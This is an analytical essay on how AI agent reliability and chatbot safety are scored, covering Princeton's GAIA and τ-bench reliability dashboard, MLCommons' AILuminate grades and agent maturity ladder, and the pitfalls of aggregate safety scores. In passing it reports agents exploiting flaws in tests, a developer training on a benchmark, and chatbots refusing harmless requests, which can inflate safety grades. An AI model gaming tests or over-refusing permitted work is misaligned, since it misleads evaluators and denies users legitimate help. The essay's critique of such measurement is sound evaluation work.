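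Those figures are enough to work out pass^k. GPT-5.5 must have succeeded in all three attempts on 18 or 19 tasks, about 70% of them, and at least once on 23 or 24, about 90%. By the same arithmetic, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks and failed every time on 16 to 18. The newer model is much better at the job, but it had mixed results on only two fewer tasks, so the models are close on outcome consistency.

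### What has improved

The table shows scores for some of the models. The GPT-5.5 scores come from Princeton University's *Agent* page for that model, and the Claude 3 Haiku scores on τ-bench come from the university's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.69 | 20.5% | 0.70 |
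| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. The raw numbers appear to support this. Averaged over both tests, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

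But the two scales aren't comparable. Claude 3 Haiku fails five times in six and still scores 0.69 on reliability, so the reliability score has much less room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much the gap to a perfect score has shrunk. Between Claude 3 Haiku and the agent with the highest reliability score, the accuracy gap falls from 83 points to 25, or by 70%, while the reliability gap falls from 0.31 to 0.13, or by 58%. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by much less.

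The separate dimensions are more informative than the total. Averaged over both tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku have the same consistency score, 0.72. Agents also tend to choose similar actions from run to run but in different orders. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for the consistency of its mix of actions and 0.53 for the consistency of their order.

Predictability has improved most, from 0.43 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.82 for GPT-5.5. In a comparison using Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, overall reliability rose from 0.81 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, and predictability accounts for nearly two-thirds of that gain.

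Some of this is just accuracy again. An agent that always reported its own average success rate, a, would get a Brier score of 1 − a(1 − a). At GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench that comes to 0.837, and GPT-5.5 actually scored 0.844. Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse on GAIA than this trivial rule, with 0.80 against 0.835. (An agent couldn't follow the rule without knowing its average in advance, but a company that has tested the agent could.)

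Discrimination avoids this problem, and it has improved much less. Rabanser and colleagues found gains on τ-bench but negligible gains on GAIA, where some recent models got worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench, so its confidence is almost useless for identifying which tasks it got wrong. A company couldn't rely on that confidence to decide which cases to pass to staff.

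Robustness is high in almost every case except when requests are reworded. On GAIA, scores for reworded requests range from 0.66 to 1.00. The researchers suggest that wording matters less on τ-bench because an airline agent has only a few valid actions. On the open web, a slight misreading can change what the agent does from the first search onward.

### Safety outside the average

To measure safety, GPT-4o reads a record of each attempt and looks for broken rules, such as an incorrect refund or access to an account without checking the customer's identity. It also rates how serious each violation is. The software then assigns a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and an attempt with several violations gets the weight of the worst one. The safety score is

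1 − (share of attempts with a violation) × (average weight of those violations).

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of the overall average because serious violations are rare, and averaging would hide them. They say that evaluators should instead treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

Safety is rightly scored separately, but the safety score is itself an average, so it also hides rare, severe harm. An agent that causes the gravest class of harm, such as deleting a company's data, in 1% of attempts scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that makes a minor slip in 4% of attempts gets the same score. The weights also understate the severity of leaks. GPT-4o is instructed to rate exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, a range labelled "high", but the scoring software counts scores as high as 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5.

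GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety on τ-bench. It broke a rule in 6.4% of attempts, and the violations had an average severity weight of 0.6. Since only the most serious class has a weight above 0.5, at least one violation must have been in that class. Including safety in the overall average would have raised GPT-5.5's reliability from 0.89 to 0.90.

A company that wanted a hard constraint would have to set a separate limit on the most serious violations and test far more than this. Even if an agent had no such violations in 78 independent attempts, the upper confidence bound on their rate would be about 3.8%. The researchers also acknowledge that an AI judge has its own reliability problems, and they leave checks by human experts to future work.

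### Is reliability separate from capability?

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, unless both are perfect. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can always report full confidence, which supports the objection that better models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but say it has little practical importance. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests.

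Across the dashboard's 15 agents, average accuracy predicts overall reliability quite well, with a correlation of 0.92, but ten more points of accuracy go with only about 0.026 more reliability. Part of the correlation comes from the Brier score's dependence on accuracy, so it isn't clean evidence that capable agents behave more dependably.

On GAIA alone, the correlation between reliability and accuracy is weaker, at 0.76. Three agents have the same reliability score of 0.82 but accuracies of 26%, 55% and 76%, so the score clearly reflects something besides accuracy. A buyer who looked only at reliability would treat an agent that answers about a quarter of the questions correctly as equal to one that answers about three quarters correctly. To avoid this mistake, the researchers recommended to NIST that the scores for each dimension be published alongside accuracy.

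Safety-critical industries don't require the three dimensions to be weighted equally, and Rabanser and colleagues concede that their choices are subjective. Different choices can change the rankings a lot. Claude 3 Haiku ranks last of the 15 agents on overall reliability, and GPT-5.5 ranks sixth. On outcome consistency alone, Claude 3 Haiku ranks fifth, ahead of GPT-5.5 in seventh.

Consistency isn't always desirable either. Someone who asks for ideas for a birthday party doesn't want the same list every time, and an agent that varies its steps may get around obstacles better. The researchers reply that users can change the weights or drop a metric that doesn't suit them. That works for a company choosing its own agent, but not for a public ranking, which has to use one set of weights for everybody.

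The small number of tests is a harder objection to answer, and Rabanser and colleagues list it as a limitation. They also list their use of a single *scaffold* for each test, which is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models with the same questions, and found that changing the scaffold could move one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. That is larger than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on GAIA. The scores therefore describe a model in a particular scaffold, and a different scaffold could well change how the models rank.

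Starace compared scaffolds, not generations of models, so the study doesn't test whether reliability lags behind accuracy. The Princeton researchers repeated their analysis with newer models and again found small gains on τ-bench. On GAIA, they found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. This extends the original result but isn't an independent check, because the same team used the same two tests and formulas. The newest model on the dashboard dates from May 2026, so the trend since then is unknown.

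## What do the MLCommons product grades measure?

The Princeton scores are mostly useful to people who build or study agents, while MLCommons, a nonprofit association that runs benchmarks for the AI industry, publishes grades for people who buy AI products. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to prompts designed to provoke one. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) call it a benchmark of "risk and reliability", but it doesn't measure reliability in the engineering sense, because a chatbot can get a top grade without doing anything useful.

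### How a chatbot gets its grade

The test covers 12 categories of hazard:

- five physical ones: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas
- five nonphysical ones: nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property
- two that are harmful only in some contexts: sexual content, and specialized advice on legal, medical, financial or electoral matters

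Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category, and MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers can't train on them. Developers can practice on another 12,000. Some prompts are direct requests of the kind a malicious or vulnerable person might make, and others use a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher.

The chatbot answers each prompt once, and a group of AI judges decides whether the answer breaks the rules. To train and check the judges, MLCommons had three people label each answer in a sample and used the majority verdict. It keeps the judges secret because a developer who had them could use them to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score even if the chatbot isn't perfectly safe.

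The *violation rate* S is the share of answers that break the rules. MLCommons then divides it by the violation rate of a reference system:

S* = S(product) / S(reference).

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their rates as the reference rate. It repeats this for each hazard, so every product gets one overall grade and 12 hazard grades.

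| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | violation rate of at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most half the reference rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | at least 1.5 times but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate |

Only the Excellent grade has an absolute threshold, which allows at most 12 violations in 12,000 answers. Ghosh and colleagues set it well beyond what chatbots achieved at the time, to encourage progress.

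### What counts as a violation

The judges grade specialized advice on whether it includes a disclaimer, not on whether it is accurate. A chatbot would pass if it gave the wrong voter registration deadline but suggested checking with the election office, and it would fail if it gave the right deadline with no disclaimer. The voting test that NPR described would have failed the first answer and passed the second.

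A refusal also counts as a pass. MLCommons acknowledges in its Q&A page, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, that a system could avoid all hazardous behavior while producing nothing useful. It considers such a system an outlier, and among commercial chatbots it probably is. But a vendor could still improve its grade by making a chatbot refuse more often, and the grade would not show how many harmless requests the chatbot now refuses.

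MLCommons is stricter about configurations. It grades a complete chatbot with fixed instructions, filters and settings, and treats any change that affects the answers as a new system. Anyone who adds new instructions to a graded chatbot must present the result as untested. So if the company in the earlier examples builds its billing assistant on a chatbot graded Very Good, the assistant has no grade.

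### The same product with a different grade

Because most grades are relative, a product's grade can change when the product hasn't. Take a chatbot that gives a violating answer to 1% of the prompts:

| Reference rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | Very Good |
| 1% | 1 | Good |
| 0.6% | 1.67 | Fair |
| 0.3% | 3.33 | Poor |

Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone. A moving reference is sensible for a buyer comparing products on the same day but confusing for someone who tracks one product over several years. A fall from Very Good to Fair could mean that the product got worse or that small open models got better. Publishing the violation rate beside the grade would let readers tell the difference.

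The grades will also stop being distinct if the reference's violation rate falls low enough. At a reference rate of 0.2%, half the reference rate is 0.1%, so every product that qualifies for Very Good also qualifies for Excellent. At a reference rate of 0.03%, a product with a violation rate of 0.1% would meet the conditions for both Excellent and Poor.

An overall grade can also hide a serious weakness in one category. Suppose a chatbot gives a violating answer to 20% of the self-harm prompts and to no others. That is 200 violations in 12,000 answers, or 1.7%, which earns an overall grade of Good if the reference rate is between about 1.1% and 3.3%. The hazard grade would probably reveal the problem, but a buyer would have to look past the overall grade to see it. If the reference fails on 2% of self-harm prompts, the chatbot's failure rate is ten times as high, and it gets Poor in that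 category.

### Can one grade support a yes-or-no decision?

Ghosh and colleagues want a single overall grade to help nontechnical people make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy or release a system. MLCommons continued in this direction in February 2026, when it announced plans for a "risk label" that would condense benchmark results for decision-makers and non-specialists (MLCommons, 2026).

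The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power". They can reveal a problem, but a good result shows only that the testers found no critical weakness. By that reasoning, a Poor grade can justify rejecting a product, but approving one requires evidence beyond a Very Good grade.

The question-and-answer page is less consistent, describing Good as a "competitive" level of safety in one answer and as the "minimum acceptable" level in the next. The first description fits the method, which compares a product with two small open models. The calculation does not show that those models are acceptable for any particular use.

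For the billing assistant, the grade would cover only a small part of the risk, because hardly any customers with a billing dispute ask about hazards such as making nerve gas. If one conversation in 5,000 contained a prompt like those in the test, and the assistant gave a violating answer to 1% of them, it would produce one violation in 500,000 conversations, or about one every three and a half months. In the same period, the company's 2.5% limit would allow more than 12,000 serious billing failures. The grade is more informative for general chatbots, which MLCommons designed it for.

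Ghosh and colleagues also list limits on what the test can find even in a general chatbot. Each item is one prompt and one answer, so the test misses harm that develops over a long conversation. It also leaves out expert attackers, who would get a substantially higher violation rate, and hazards such as bias and inaccurate medical advice. An international team wrote the guidelines in American English and followed US cultural norms.

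The prompts are also artificial. MLCommons didn't use recorded prompts from real malicious or vulnerable users, partly because of privacy. Its developers compared the lengths of their prompts with those in a public collection of real chats, but according to their own checklist, they made no fuller comparison with prompts from a system in use. The checklist was an early version of BenchRisk, a method for assessing benchmarks. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) applies BenchRisk to AILuminate and other benchmarks.

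### Judge error and chance

According to Ghosh and colleagues, the judges are the largest known source of error in the scores. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable answers. Ghosh and colleagues show the effect as an error band around each product's score. The band can span several grades and is wider for worse products.

They argue that the effect on grades is much smaller than it looks, because the judges make the same mistakes when they score the reference. This is only partly right. False alarms add a similar amount to both rates, which moves the ratio towards 1 instead of leaving it unchanged. Suppose the judges catch 95% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable answers, and the reference has a true violation rate of 2%:

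| True violation rate | True grade | Rate the judges report | Reported ratio | Reported grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 1.0% | 0.35 | Very Good |
| 0.5% | Very Good | 1.5% | 0.51 | Good |
| 6% | Poor | 6.6% | 2.3 | Fair |

These invented error rates make the best products look worse than they are and the worst product look better. No product could get Excellent unless the judges wrongly flagged fewer than about one in 1,000 acceptable answers.

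MLCommons' question-and-answer page says the test has enough prompts to limit the impact of wrong judgements. Adding prompts reduces errors that vary randomly from one answer to the next, but not a consistent tendency to flag acceptable answers.

More prompts do reduce chance differences between samples, so the overall grade is much more dependable in this respect than the hazard grades. Suppose a product and the reference both have a true violation rate of 1%, so the correct grade is Good. If their violations are independent, chance alone gives the product a different overall grade far less than 1% of the time. For a single hazard, with 1,000 prompts and about ten violations each for the product and the reference, this happens nearly 30% of the time. One Fair among the 12 hazard grades therefore gives a buyer only weak evidence of a problem, while a Poor based on 200 violations is a clear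 warning.

### Published grades and languages

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English results for 15 systems. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE got Very Good. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro got Good. These models date from 2024, so their grades are weak evidence about what the same companies sell now.

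The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, includes a later set of results. It lists Mistral Large as Very Good with external safety filters and Good without them. In MLCommons' earlier list, the filtered version ranked below the systems graded Very Good. A new reference, revised judges or different filter settings could explain the change, but a buyer can't tell which from the grade alone.

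The French results cover only three systems. Mistral Large with filters got Very Good, while Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini got Good. Gemma's French grade is lower than its English one, but that doesn't necessarily mean it is less safe in French. Gemma and Phi are both small open models, so they probably formed the reference. In that case, the worse of the two has a ratio of exactly 1 and gets Good. The better one also gets Good if it has more than half as many violations as the worse one.

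xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA each had a system that met the requirements for inclusion, but they don't appear in the published grades. MLCommons says the providers of such systems either prohibit benchmarking or asked it to omit their results. Buyers therefore can't assume that the grades represent the whole market, especially if companies are more likely to withdraw when they expect a bad grade.

MLCommons released the French version, v1.1, on February 11, 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). Its Chinese version, v0.5, is a demonstration that grades 15 unnamed systems: three Very Good, ten Good and two Fair. The Hindi version is still in development, according to MLCommons' benchmark page. MLCommons also planned a test combining text and images for summer 2026 because, according to its *The Performance and Representation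 Gap* (2026), models give better answers about the Global North than about the Global South.

The rules for judging answers have also changed. They had reached version 1.4 by October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a separate test of resistance to attacks, uses that version. Judges now give each answer two scores, one for how far it legitimizes harmful behavior and one for how far it enables such behavior. A separate document defines which scores count as violations, so MLCommons can make the definition stricter without rescoring the answers, but violation rates from before and after such a change would not be comparable.

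### Other letter grades

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, grades AI models from A to F. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes ratings for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation, which make up the overall grade. The group planned to update the grades monthly. At launch, it tested each model with more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 attack prompts.

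Here "reliability" means that a model's answers vary little when testers repeat a prompt. As with the Princeton consistency score, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time could score well. The attack tests are fairly small. If a model resisted all of 200 independent attacks, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be about 1.5%. Because transparency and reputation count towards the overall grade, a vendor could perhaps improve it by publishing better documentation, without changing the model's behavior.

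The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies instead of products. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest grade and fails xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last, even though its filtered model had earlier earned a grade of Very Good from MLCommons. The two results don't conflict, because the index assesses matters such as governance, safety research and transparency, while AILuminate assesses answers to prompts.

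### A ladder for agents

MLCommons has proposed a different design for AI agents. It first asked companies and researchers what evaluations they would need before launching an agent in 2026 that could take limited actions, such as placing an order or issuing a refund. The resulting proposal, *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), assesses an agent on one task at a time and requires it to pass each level before testers move on to the next.

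| Level | Name | What the agent has to show on this task |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Research Grade | research benchmarks suggest it may be able to do the task |
| R1 | Capable | it does the task correctly in usual circumstances |
| R2 | Bounded | it doesn't act outside the task |
| R3a | Confidential | it protects confidential information |
| R3b | Controlled | it asks for consent to major actions, and the user can stop it |
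| R3c | Robust | it copes with unusual circumstances |
| R4 | Secure | it resists attackers and can't be used to attack others |
| R5 | Reliable | it is predictable, explains its actions and is consistently helpful |

Testers can check the three R3 levels in parallel. In one fictional example, an agent negotiates car sales. It is capable, bounded and controlled, since a manager has to approve every deal, but it may tell customers the lowest price the dealer would accept. A dealer who knows this can decide whether to try the agent anyway, but a single overall grade would not show the problem.

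"Reliable" is an unfortunate name for the top level, R5, because reliability in the engineering sense is closer to R1 and R3c. McGregor and colleagues use R5 as a catch-all for properties that the earlier levels don't cover. An agent could therefore fail to reach "Reliable" because it explains itself badly, even if it almost never makes a mistake.

### Passing in order and averaging

MLCommons illustrates the ladder with invented scores for agents that order stock for a small shop. The averages in the last column are not part of its illustration:

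| Agent | R0 | R1 | R2 | R3a | R3b | R3c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BodegaBot | 98% | 90% | 95% | pending | 84% | 23% | 78% |
| InventoryAI | 95% | 54% | not eligible | not eligible | not eligible | not eligible | 74.5% |

The agents' averages are only 3.5 points apart, but BodegaBot has passed R2 on the ladder and InventoryAI hasn't passed R1. BodegaBot can do the job in ordinary circumstances and stays within its scope, but it handles unusual situations badly. InventoryAI does well on the research benchmark because its developer trained it on that benchmark, but it fails nearly half of the independent test.

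Averaging also penalizes an agent for taking harder tests. BodegaBot's average was 92% before the robustness test lowered it. InventoryAI avoids a similar drop because it never reaches that test. The ladder doesn't have this problem, because a high score at one level can't make up for a low score at another.

The grading system's main weakness is that grades depend on where testers set the pass marks, and version 0.1 doesn't set any. McGregor and colleagues say only that performance should reach a reasonable level for real use, and they leave the decision to start R1 testing partly to qualitative judgement. If the pass mark for R1 were 90%, an agent that scored 89% could not proceed, although the one-point difference might be due to chance.

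### What the real agents achieved

McGregor and colleagues also looked at real agents on four tasks, using existing research benchmarks. By December 2025, no agent had reached R1, and MLCommons had not yet built an R1 test.

| Task | Finding |
|---|---|
| Airline booking | not ready for R1 testing |
| Retail orders | not ready for R1 testing |
| Mobile phone support | not ready for R1 testing |
| Running a vending machine | may be ready for R1 testing |

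The scores for the first three tasks use pass^k with four attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would score only 66%, because all four attempts must succeed.

The vending machine result is harder to interpret because the score is profit as a percentage of a $10,000 target, which McGregor and colleagues call arbitrary, rather than a success rate. They also note that results vary enormously between runs and that a small misunderstanding can ruin a run. An agent could therefore have a high average profit and still bankrupt some of its owners, so they were right to write "may" and ask for a closer look.

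They treat low scores on research benchmarks as strong evidence that agents aren't ready, and high scores as weak evidence that they are. They're right about high scores, because agents can exploit flaws in a test. But low scores are strong evidence only if the answer keys are correct, and nearly half of the original airline tasks had errors. If the airline results used those tasks, the results understate what the agents can do.

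Agents have improved since then. In the Princeton tests, GPT-5.5 completed about 70% of the airline tasks on all three attempts, but without a pass mark, nobody can say whether that would be enough for R1 testing.

McGregor and colleagues defend the order of the levels by arguing that nobody will care whether an agent is secure or protects secrets if it can't do the job. The order saves a lot of testing and makes sense for a buyer who waits for the results. But a company may launch a customer-service agent that fails one request in five and have staff deal with the failures. That agent might never be tested for confidentiality, even though it would already have access to customers' accounts.

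## What does a single safety score hide?

An average can give two very different products similar scores, as it did with MLCommons' hypothetical shop agents. An average is one kind of *aggregate score*, a single number or grade computed from several measurements. What an aggregate score hides depends on how its publisher combines the measurements.

### Strengths that cancel weaknesses

Suppose the company rates its billing assistant from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, including how well it protects account details, and takes a plain average. If the privacy rating falls from 1 to 0, the average falls by 0.1. But if the other nine ratings each rise by 0.12, the overall score ends up higher than before, even though the assistant now leaks account details.

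Giving privacy more weight doesn't solve this. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that under any weighted average, one system can score higher than another while doing worse on whichever quality matters most. Lonkar's subject is software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a misspelt description hardly matters but a lost minus sign does. The score is

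S = Σ w_k × q_k,

where each rating q_k is between 0 and 1, and the weights w_k are positive and add up to 1. Let the critical quality have weight w. Give system A a rating of 0 on that quality and 1 on everything else, so A scores 1 − w. Give system B the same rating b on everything, so B scores b. Whenever b is above 0 and below 1 − w, A has the higher score although B is better on the critical quality. Even if privacy carries half the weight, an assistant with no privacy and perfect ratings elsewhere scores 0.5, and beats one that gets 0.45 on everything.

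The proof shows only that such pairs can exist, and real products are rarely so lopsided. But the score also hides smaller differences. If a quality with weight w falls by d, the score stays the same when the other ratings rise by an average of d × w/(1 − w).

A *geometric mean*, which multiplies the ratings and takes a root, is stricter because a single 0 makes the whole score 0. But if no rating is 0, high ratings can still offset a low one. With four equally weighted qualities, a product rated 0.2, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.67, higher than a product rated 0.6 on all four, which scores 0.6.

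### Equal averages of unequal losses

A frequent small loss and a rare large one can cost the same on average. If one assistant has a 1% chance of costing the company $1 in each conversation, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing it $1,000, both have an expected loss of $0.01 per conversation.

Over 10,000 conversations, one assistant's $1 errors cost about $100, give or take $20, while the other's $1,000 error has a 90% chance of not happening. Treating the two assistants as equal is reasonable for a company with many millions of conversations, but not for a small firm that couldn't absorb a $1,000 loss.

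A pass rate makes the two errors look different, 99% against 99.999%, because it counts failures and ignores their size. Testing makes the difference look even larger. In 1,000 test conversations, the company would see about ten of the $1 errors and have a 99% chance of never seeing the $1,000 error.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

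They also show how to convert a failure rate into an expected legal cost. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo fails on 0.6% of copyright prompts, about 1% of queries are such prompts, and 0.2% of infringements lead to a legal claim. A platform with 3.6 million queries a year would then expect 0.43 claims a year, which at $31,591 per claim would cost about $13,600.

The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to a typical award but can be far below the ordinary average. Yu and colleagues put an award two standard deviations higher at $2.9 million. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the ordinary average is about $400,000, and the expected liability rises to about $175,000 a year. A calculation meant to account for severity can therefore miss most of it by using the logarithmic average.

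### How often each hazard comes up

Real users don't ask about every hazard equally often. Yu and colleagues therefore propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how common that category is in real use:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, with refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four printed results don't match the formula:

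| Category | Non-refusal rate | Share of all queries | Printed exposure | Correct exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The printed figure for violence can't be right, because it implies that the model answers more violent requests than it receives. The correction changes which category looks worst. Violence has nearly ten times the exposure of sexual content in the printed version, but about a sixth of it after the correction.

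Their main point still holds after the correction. Weighting the four categories equally gives an average failure rate of 10.4%, but weighting them by real use gives 15.4%, and sexual content accounts for 85% of the failures. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, but many are probably milder. It also counts every answer as a failure, including harmless ones.

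A score that weights failures by prevalence but not severity can also hide serious problems. If the model stopped refusing self-harm requests altogether, total exposure would rise by less than 5% because those requests are so rare, yet few people would consider that a small change.

Yu and colleagues include both factors in a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. For scenarios involving a suicide attempt, they estimate that gpt-5.6-sol has about 14 times the "potential-harm burden" of claude-sonnet-5. This mostly reflects the number of users, since they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Dividing each burden by the number of monthly interactions gives 0.34 for gpt-5.6-sol and 0.52 for claude-sonnet-5, so claude-sonnet-5 has the higher burden per interaction. The total is useful to a health official deciding where to look first, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs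 the figure per interaction.

### Average, worst case or something else

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sort 19 public benchmarks under these headings and score 18 models from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. They rewrite each test item in several ways and embed it in a realistic work scenario. Users of their dashboard can choose between a model's average score and a worst-case score, which uses only the lowest result for each item.

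Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have the same average score, 72.4. In the worst case, Llama scores 35.8 and Gemma 50.3, so Llama's answers depend much more on how somebody presents the request. All 18 models lose between 14 and 37 points from the average to the worst case, but none moves more than two places in the ranking. The average is therefore a good guide to how these models rank, but it is a poor guide to how low their scores can fall.

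The worst-case score doesn't measure how often the model fails in use either. As with pass^k, each extra version of an item gives the model another chance to fail, so adding versions lowers the score. The score is also an average over items, so many good results can hide a few terrible ones.

The rule for combining categories can matter more than the view. In the worst-case view, xAI scores 65.4 for weapons, 71.2 for cyberattacks, 60.2 for loss of control and 41.4 for manipulation. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, scores 62.8, 61.1, 65.0 and 48.1. The dashboard takes a plain average and puts xAI ahead, but several other reasonable rules favor Z.ai:

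| Rule | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 59.6 | 59.3 |
| Average with manipulation counted twice | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| Geometric mean | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| Lowest category | 41.4 | 48.1 |
| Scaled to the range of all nine developers | 71 | 74 |
| Scaled to the range of the top five developers | 40 | 38 |

The order changes if the weight on manipulation rises from 25% to more than about 28%, and hardly anyone could justify choosing one of those weights over the other.

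In the last two rows, each category is rescaled so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 100, and then the categories are averaged. With all nine developers included, manipulation scores are close together, so each point in that category counts for more and Z.ai leads. Without the four lowest-ranked developers, the ranges change and xAI leads, although neither company's models have changed. Any score relative to other products, including AILuminate's grades, has this weakness.

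The 0.3-point gap between xAI and Z.ai is probably too small to mean anything, so it is sensible to treat them as tied. The manipulation scores that determine their order are also the least certain. A human checker found that the rewritten items kept the original harm in 83% of sampled cases overall, but in only 67% for manipulation.

### Tests that reward opposite behavior

Averaging makes most sense when the tests measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, checked this with a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a test-taker with an ability θ, and each prompt as a question with a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The chance of a safe answer is

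P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

One study tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, and looked for common factors in the results of the 134 models with complete data. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%. The three were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

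The evidence for three factors is weaker than the evidence against a single factor. A variant of the statistical test supported two factors, and two of the three factors are based on only two benchmarks each. The factor labels are also imprecise, since one of the benchmarks under "truthfulness" tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on two tests of harmful requests correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on a test of harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging such tests can give very different products the same score. An assistant that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 45% of harmless ones averages 70%, as does one that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones.

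A safety score that leaves out harmless requests doesn't show whether a model refuses them. Emmerson and colleagues test whether models answer legitimate security questions, because a model that refused to write any code would otherwise look perfectly safe on cyberattacks, but they exclude the results from their grades and publish them separately. Anthropic has the best overall safety score, 73.5, and the worst score on legitimate questions, 54.6. Mistral has the worst safety score, 17.9, and the best score on legitimate questions, 98.8. A security company choosing a model would need both scores.

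### Safety or capability?

A safety score can also rise simply because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term to mean presenting such gains as progress in safety. They combined 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the tests to spread the models' scores as widely as possible. They then compared how the models ranked on that score with how they ranked on various safety tests.

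Two tests of how well chatbots satisfy human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated with capability at 0.79 and 0.62. Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so these two behaved much like ordinary capability tests, which is unsurprising for tests of preference. The gains can still matter to customers, since an assistant that quotes fewer wrong late fees does less harm whatever the reason. But the correlations weaken a claim that the developer's safety work produced the improvement.

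*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether recorded agent sessions are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe sessions a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general-knowledge test, but the share of harmless sessions that models recognized as harmless correlated at only 0.16. Whether R-Judge is mainly a capability test therefore depends on which metric is used.

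F1 has another problem. If a share π of the sessions are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

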